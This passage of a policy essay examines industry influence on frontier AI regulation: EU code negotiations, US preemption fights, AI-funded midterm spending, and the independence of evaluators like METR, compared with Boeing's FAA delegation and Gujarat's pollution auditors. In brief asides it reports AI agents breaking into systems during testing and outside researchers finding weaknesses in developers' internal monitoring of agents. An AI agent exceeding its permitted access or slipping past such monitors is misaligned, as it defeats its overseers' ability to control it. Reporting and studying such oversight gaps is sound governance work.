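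Early drafts required developers to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the third draft only listed it as a risk to consider. This change fits their complaint, since developers had wanted a shorter list of required risks. The experts could also reasonably have decided that other European laws already dealt with discrimination and that this code should concentrate on catastrophes. Some separate meetings were probably unavoidable, because developers have to explain how their models work to the people writing the technical rules. Publishing full minutes would have let outsiders compare what companies said in those meetings with the next draft.

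The final code, published in July 2025, still asked for outside evaluation, with exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Mistral had joined dozens of European companies in asking for a two-year pause in the Act. The EU later postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but the duties on general-purpose models began on time.

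Corrosive capture can also occur after a law takes effect, if regulators don't enforce it. The Commission gained its power to fine these developers in August 2026. On 4 December 2026, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, over their AI agents' break-ins during testing. Both companies had signed the code, so signing evidently hasn't protected them from scrutiny. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, this loophole could matter more than any reluctance to enforce the Act.

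### Attempts to override the states

In 2025, House Republicans tried to cancel state frontier AI laws by putting a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into President Trump's tax bill. OpenAI and Google had already asked the White House for federal rules that would override state ones. Amodei warned that the ban would leave the country with "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop", as quoted by CNA. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general also opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

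Trump tried another route that December, with an executive order authorising federal lawsuits against states whose AI laws he thought hindered innovation. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to Pillsbury (2026). Musk had endorsed a stricter AI bill in another state less than two years before xAI's lawsuit, but the two laws dealt with different risks, so he may not have changed his mind about either.

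By 2026 the argument had moved from whether Congress should override state laws to what should replace them. In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a bipartisan draft that would have temporarily suspended some state laws while creating federal rules. Even Anthropic, which had opposed the ban, drafted a bill that would have overridden some state laws. By September, OpenAI wanted its national framework to be mandatory.

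A federal law with equal or stronger duties would resolve the complaint about conflicting state rules without reducing protection. The proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws included no federal duties to replace them, so it would have been corrosive by almost any standard. It is also the clearest case in this record of industry pressure failing. So far New York and California have kept their laws despite the threat of a federal ban, though the threat may have made other states more cautious.

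### Money from rival camps

The dispute over state laws carried over into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), launched in August 2025 to support candidates who favoured light national rules. It and its affiliates raised $50.8 million that year, according to federal filings reported in Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Major backers included Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their investment firm, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who gave their own money.

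Its rival, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter rules and oppose overriding state laws without a strong federal replacement. Amodei gave it $1 million. WYSU (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, in February 2026. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, says the company has barred the nonprofit from spending the donated money on elections. That restriction may have little effect, since a gift that pays for other work frees other donors' money for campaigns.

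Sledge's analysis of federal records found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. They spent $21.3 million, or 42%, for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in New York City. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives a slightly higher total, with $15 million from Public First to support him and $8 million from Leading the Future to defeat him.

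Bores lost in June even though his side spent nearly twice as much as his opponents. Many people still took his defeat as proof of the industry's power. The winning side also lost future donations. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million, and Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again.

### What the November results can tell us

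Both networks grew more cautious after the primaries. Sledge reports that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, and thinks they had noticed how unpopular AI had become. But two committees allied with Leading the Future took one large risk, spending $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. She lost, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

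| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |
| Share elected | 85% | 59% |

The percentages, based on NDTV Profit's totals, don't measure influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, and a group can get a high success rate by funding people who would have won anyway. A fair test would compare similar candidates with and without the group's money, but there were too few close races to do this.

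Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that Public First also ran advertisements for him, citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption. He won and came out in favour of state AI rules that Leading the Future's donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's largest beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails.

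Public First, a group backed by Anthropic's chief executive, helped elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, to the House. Wiener had earlier amended SB 1047 to meet Anthropic's concerns, so a suspicious observer could see the group's support as a reward. But he also wrote two of the strictest frontier AI bills any American legislature had passed at the time, and both applied to Anthropic.

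Two-thirds of voters in an exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, but frontier safety law was probably not their main concern. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) emphasises anger about data centres, which none of these laws regulates. The new Congress will therefore feel pressure to act on AI, but voters have not made clear what they want it to do.

Money may still be more useful for blocking a law than for passing one, because a donor who wants no law has to persuade far fewer people than one who wants a strong law. A bill usually needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, so even with 56 seats the Democrats would need four Republicans.

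### Which way the companies pushed

The leading developers took different sides on most of these rules.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Sought changes, then cautiously favourable | Supported | Signed |
| **OpenAI** | Opposed | Wanted other frameworks to count as compliance | Signed |
| **Google** | Opposed | No public position | Signed |
| **Meta** | Opposed | Opposed, then welcomed the signed law | Refused |

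Anthropic took a different position from OpenAI, Google and Meta on both Californian bills, and from OpenAI and Google on preemption in 2025. Meta differed from the other three on the European code. People connected with OpenAI and Anthropic then paid for opposing campaigns in the same primary. Google was silent on SB 53, but trade groups that count it as a member opposed the bill.

Despite these disagreements, the companies' requests on record were mostly for weaker rules, with later reports, smaller fines, fewer powers for officials and fewer people protected as whistleblowers. Even Anthropic, which supported more regulation than its rivals, spent much of 2024 trying to make SB 1047 less strict. The changes to which developers the laws covered mostly exempted small ones, and the one clear request to include them failed. This record supports the worry about corrosive capture much better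 than the worry about entry barriers.

Not every weakening was necessarily capture. Some of the original duties were badly drafted or premature, and SB 1047's supporters could not point to an agreed standard for a safe model. The cut in fines and the narrower duty to report stolen models are harder to justify. For those two changes, someone could plausibly complete the first two steps of Carpenter and Moss's standard by identifying a public interest and a move away from it. They could not yet complete the third, which requires identifying who sought the changes, because Wiener's office would not say who had asked for what.

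Comparing drafts also cannot show when company influence kept a bill from being written. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent to defeat Bores might decide not to write an AI bill at all.

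## Can those who check developers be independent of them?

Nearly every serious proposal for regulating frontier AI relies on someone outside the company to check its work. From 1 January 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to commission an independent audit of their compliance and publish a summary, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). But the developer hires its own auditor, which may make the audit less independent.

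An assessor's independence depends on the answers to five questions:

1. *Who pays?* An assessor that lives on a company's fees has a reason to keep the company happy.
2. *Who chooses the assessor?* A company that makes the choice can avoid strict assessors, even if somebody else pays them.
3. *Who writes the test?* A company that helps to write it can keep its own weak points out of it.
4. *Who may publish?* If the company controls publication, the public learns only what the company is willing to admit.
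5. *Who can act on a bad result?* An honest report may change nothing if the company it criticises is the only reader with any power.

An assessor can do well on some of these and badly on others. METR takes no fees from Anthropic, for example, but Anthropic decided to let METR in and could decide not to invite it back.

### Six researchers inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and Altman said OpenAI would also give evaluators access. On 15 October Anthropic said that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. At that point, OpenAI had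 only promised access.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can dispute them in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR alone in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

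METR had to bargain for its terms. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One source said Anthropic had since become more open. A statute could have set such terms for every evaluator, including small ones with less bargaining power than METR.

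Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But METR lacks those inspectors' authority. A bank can't choose its inspectors or send them home, and the regulator can order the bank to change what it does.

Even with legal powers, bank inspectors have struggled to stay independent of the banks. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. His 2009 report described excessive deference to the banks and quoted one employee: "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." This is the cultural capture that Kwak described. METR's six researchers share offices with people who are friendly, clever and worried about many of the same dangers, so they probably face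 more of this pressure than a bank inspector does. METR could rotate them, but each replacement would need time to learn how the company works.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

A separate METR project shows how important the right to publish is. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

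METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate, and said 1.3 or 3 times the old rate wouldn't be surprising.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. By that measure, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Someone with only these figures could conclude that Anthropic had barely sped up or that it had almost tripled its pace.

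METR had more evidence to work with. However, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and list the important evidence it had to leave out, but it acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

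Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The safety argument is reasonable, but it justifies the same deletions as the commercial one, so outsiders can't tell which reason led to a particular redaction. It is also only a reason to keep the evidence from rivals. A government body with secure offices could read the full version and say publicly whether it supported METR's conclusions.

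The embedded team's terms are better on paper because Anthropic can redact only certain categories of information. But a company could interpret those categories broadly, and they include details of model architecture. METR's first few reports under the new terms will be better evidence of how the terms work in practice than the announcement is.

METR's access gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version that METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public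 wording was defensible, but it made Anthropic sound more certain than it was that the figure was below two.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, but it could only publish this opinion. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended share-sale filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, "based on what we expect from future models". Anthropic made that decision itself, though METR's review may have influenced it.

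### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

David Sacks had attacked METR before either report appeared. In his September post, which Townhall reprinted, he called it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". He gave no details there, but some evidence supports the claim.

METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a source of donations. Much of the money the fund directs comes from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. According to Longterm Wiki, Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, as was Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major funder of AI safety work. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano founded. Christiano and Amodei had both been technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that Moskovitz funded.

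Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that it competes with frontier developers for the staff it needs. An evaluator who might later want a job at Anthropic has a reason to soften criticism of the company.

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AISI, and it has a small contract with the EU AI Office. METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need developers' fees to survive. It does use significant amounts of free model access from the companies, some of it for its own research and engineering. That saves METR money, so it is slightly less financially independent of them than its refusal of payment suggests.

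METR has also criticised Anthropic repeatedly. In March it published new vulnerabilities that one of its staff had found in the company's internal monitoring. In May, METR (2026) said Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It objected to a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on, partly because of the small sample and how the company had framed the questions. In October, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run for its most capable models, which it did not do when the testing began.

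This record is strong evidence that METR doesn't protect Anthropic from embarrassment. It is weaker evidence against Sacks's view that people in this circle exaggerate the danger. METR's criticisms mostly say that Anthropic should be more careful or more worried, and an organisation that shared Anthropic's general outlook could easily make the same criticisms. An evaluator's report that a company's technology is improving twice as fast as before also isn't obviously bad for the company when it is preparing to sell shares.

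METR looks fairly independent of Anthropic's money but much less independent of its intellectual circle. That closeness doesn't make its findings wrong. A good check would be to give the same access to evaluators who start with different beliefs and see whether they reach the same conclusions. Anthropic is in talks with Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and has its own reasons to doubt the leading developers, but Anthropic still decides whom to invite.

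### A standards body paid for by the industry

Demis Hassabis proposed a more formal arrangement on 14 July 2026, in which frontier developers would send their models to a new American standards body up to 30 days before release. Submission would be voluntary at first, but passing the assessment could later become a condition of selling a model in the United States. He hoped to have the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day in operation, according to Axios' comparison of the two plans, *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

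Hassabis would keep company executives off the board and give seats to independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. A single body would assess everyone, so no developer could choose a lenient assessor. These are advantages over a system in which each company picks its own assessor.

His answers on money and testing are weaker. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* quotes him as saying that funding would "likely mostly come from industry". The first tests would be "developed in consultation with Frontier Labs", and the body would "eventually" create its own secret tests. Consulting developers at the start is sensible because they know the models best, but he gives no date for the independent tests, and an organisation that depends on developers for both money and advice may postpone them indefinitely.

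Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA's operating revenue in 2024 was $1.62 billion, well over half of it from regulatory fees paid by member firms, while CAISI's budget is $10 million. Industry money can evidently pay for a large regulator, which is the best argument for Hassabis's approach when Congress is reluctant to spend.

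FINRA's record is mixed. Andrew Tuch, a law professor, read all its disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013 and found that it had sanctioned only 18 investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger or a registered offering of shares. He called the self-regulation of investment bankers a failure. His count doesn't show how FINRA treated ordinary stockbrokers, who get much more of its attention. But some of FINRA's richest members do their biggest deals in investment banking, and a frontier AI regulator would have only rich members.

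Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA also enforces laws that Congress passed, and that federal courts have tied its legitimacy to the SEC's supervision. They quote Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, as finding "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately even under that supervision. Hassabis proposes federal oversight of his AI body, but Congress has not passed a frontier safety law for it to enforce, so the body would have to write the standards as well as apply them, using its members' money.

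### Auditors under the White House accord

Six companies agreed to less in the accord they signed with President Trump on 29 September. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure managers fix any problems.

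The published terms leave the choice of auditor to the company. They include no common test, no duty to publish the audit and no penalty for ignoring it. Trump called the accord morally binding. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute considered it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but wrote in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) that it left other questions unanswered.

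The board committee is the most useful part, because directors can give managers orders or replace them. How much it helps will vary between companies. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so a committee could seriously obstruct him only as long as he tolerated it. Directors at every company also have to consider shareholders, who lose money when a model is delayed.

### Boeing's engineers and the FAA

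Aviation, Amodei's preferred model for AI regulation, shows the risk of relying on a company's own staff to check its work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf. Under a system that began at Boeing in 2009, the company selected and managed these employees. About 1,500 of them, whose salaries Boeing paid and whose careers it controlled, represented the FAA inside the company. A few dozen FAA staff supervised their work.

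Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. In September 2020, the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation in a 2012 simulator session and considered the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the investigators found no evidence that any of them had told the agency.

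The same investigation cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the employees who responded, 39% had perceived undue pressure in their FAA work, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. These employees had the expertise and legal authority to raise the alarm, but they worked under Boeing managers.

Delegation was only part of the failure. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training airline pilots needed, so government employees made that decision with false information. The House investigators also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging, so employing the assessors directly would not have solved everything.

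In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept the system of delegation but changed who controls it. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and supervisors who interfere with their work can face penalties. Frontier AI is in a worse position than aviation was before the crashes, because an AI evaluator who finds something alarming can only document it, while the FAA could always refuse to certify an aircraft.

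### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with a high potential for pollution to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the report to the state's pollution regulator.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They worked with the regulator on 473 plants and assigned about half of them at random to the new rules. The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. For the plants under the new rules, the researchers changed several things at once:

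- they assigned auditors to plants at random;
- they paid every auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, set above the usual price;
- independent engineers went back to some plants and repeated the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Implausibly many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Many audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were more honest when the plant wasn't their customer.

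The plants then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator could close them or cut off their electricity and water. Gujarat adopted random assignment more widely in 2015.

The way auditors are hired affects how large a penalty is needed to keep them honest. Suppose an AI auditor makes $1 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five years. If a frank report raises the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, honesty costs the auditor an average of $2 million. If the government rechecks one audit in five and spots every false report among those it rechecks, the penalty must be at least $10 million to offset that loss. When an official assigns the auditors, the developer can't take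 the contract away, and a far smaller penalty is enough.

The experiment is a limited guide to AI. Because the researchers changed payment, assignment and checking together, nobody can say how much each contributed. The auditors were also measuring known pollutants against a fixed limit, so an engineer could repeat the test and show that the first reading was wrong. By contrast, two honest evaluators can disagree about whether an AI model is likely to deceive its users. Rechecking would work best for narrow questions, such as whether a developer ran the tests it claims to have run.

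The Gujarat reforms gave control to someone other than the company on more of the five questions than any of the AI arrangements do.

| | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | Who writes the test | Who may publish | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **METR inside Anthropic** | Donors, with free model access from Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, using some of Anthropic's measures | METR, after limited redactions | Anthropic |
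| **Hassabis's standards body** | Mostly the industry | One body assesses everyone | The body, with developers' help at first | Not settled | The body, if passing becomes mandatory |
| **White House accord** | Presumably the developer | The developer | Not specified | Not specified | The developer's board |
| **Boeing before 2020** | Boeing | Boeing, under FAA oversight | The FAA, with proposals from Boeing | Findings go to the FAA | The FAA |
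| **Gujarat, old system** | The plant | The plant | The regulator | Report goes to the regulator | The regulator |
| **Gujarat, new system** | A central fund | Random assignment | The regulator | Report goes to the regulator | The regulator |

Of the three AI arrangements, METR does best on payment, where the other two are weak. None of them yet gives anyone outside the industry the power to act on a bad result.

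### What the remedies would cost

Some remedies change how assessors are paid. A legislature could charge every frontier developer a levy, as New York plans to, and pay the assessors from it, so that no company's payment depends on what the assessors conclude. If the covered companies had $100 billion in combined AI revenue, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million, ten times CAISI's budget. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Anthropic's leaked draft bill would instead have let companies pay their own evaluators.

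A regulator funded by a levy can still depend on the companies it supervises if they can withdraw the money. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former American banking regulator, was funded by fees from the lenders it supervised, and a lender could switch to another regulator by changing its legal form. Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, moved to the office in 2007. Another lender, Washington Mutual, supplied more than a tenth of the office's revenue until 2008, when its collapse became the largest bank failure in American history. If five frontier developers shared a levy equally, each would supply a fifth. The legislature would therefore have to set the rate itself and give developers no choice of regulator.

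Assigning auditors would do more to change their incentives. Drawing them at random from an official list is easy, but finding enough qualified auditors for the list is harder. The AI auditing institute AVERI, which Miles Brundage launched in January 2026 after leading policy research at OpenAI, argues that a credible audit requires deep, secure access to a company's private information. A new team would take months to understand a developer's systems, and every extra team is another possible source of leaks. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Assigning each auditor for about three years would reduce these problems, but it would also give the auditor and the company more time to grow close.

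Publishing the agreements between evaluators and developers would cost very little. The day before Anthropic's announcement in October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access. A standard public form could cover most of this by listing who paid, how long the work lasted, what the evaluator asked to see but wasn't shown, and who could remove text. A company might respond by offering less access or wording its refusals more vaguely. Even so, readers could compare OpenAI's terms with Anthropic's, which they can't easily do now.

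Cooling-off periods, which stop assessors from joining a company they have just assessed, are much more expensive. American law already bars some senior bank examiners from working for a bank they inspected for a year after leaving their agency. Suppose an AI evaluator earns $300,000 and could earn $1 million at a developer. A one-year ban would cost that person $700,000, and a sensible candidate will consider this before taking the job. The evidence from other agencies is mixed, since patent examiners favoured their future employers but SEC lawyers mostly didn't. A short ban that covers only the companies a person has assessed seems reasonable, but a ban on joining any developer would probably drive away more good evaluators than bad ones.

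Government evaluators could be funded and chosen without the companies' involvement, and a law could give them the power to act. They would need far more staff. When senators asked about ending the delegation of safety certification work to manufacturers after the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA's acting head said the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Frontier AI has far fewer products to check, but on its present budget CAISI could not match developers' salaries for even a modest team. METR recently raised about seven times that budget.

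Public employees can also lose their independence to politicians. The White House told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on models, and nobody has reported a comparable order to METR. This is a good reason to keep private evaluators even if the government builds its own strong team. If a nonprofit and the government made the same finding, it would be harder for a minister to suppress it and for a developer to dismiss it.

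Developers and many regulators object that hardly anyone can do this work. They are right about the shortage, as METR's competition with developers for staff shows. The shortage is a strong argument against long cooling-off periods and against excluding everyone with industry experience, but a much weaker one against changing who pays and assigns existing experts. In Gujarat, many of the same audit firms produced accurate reports once the plants stopped hiring them, so the state didn't need to find more honest auditors.

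Illinois has until January 2028 to apply this lesson. It could collect the audit fees itself and assign auditors from an approved list, perhaps the one California plans to draw up. Developers would still pay for the audits that SB 315 requires, but they would not hire the auditors themselves.
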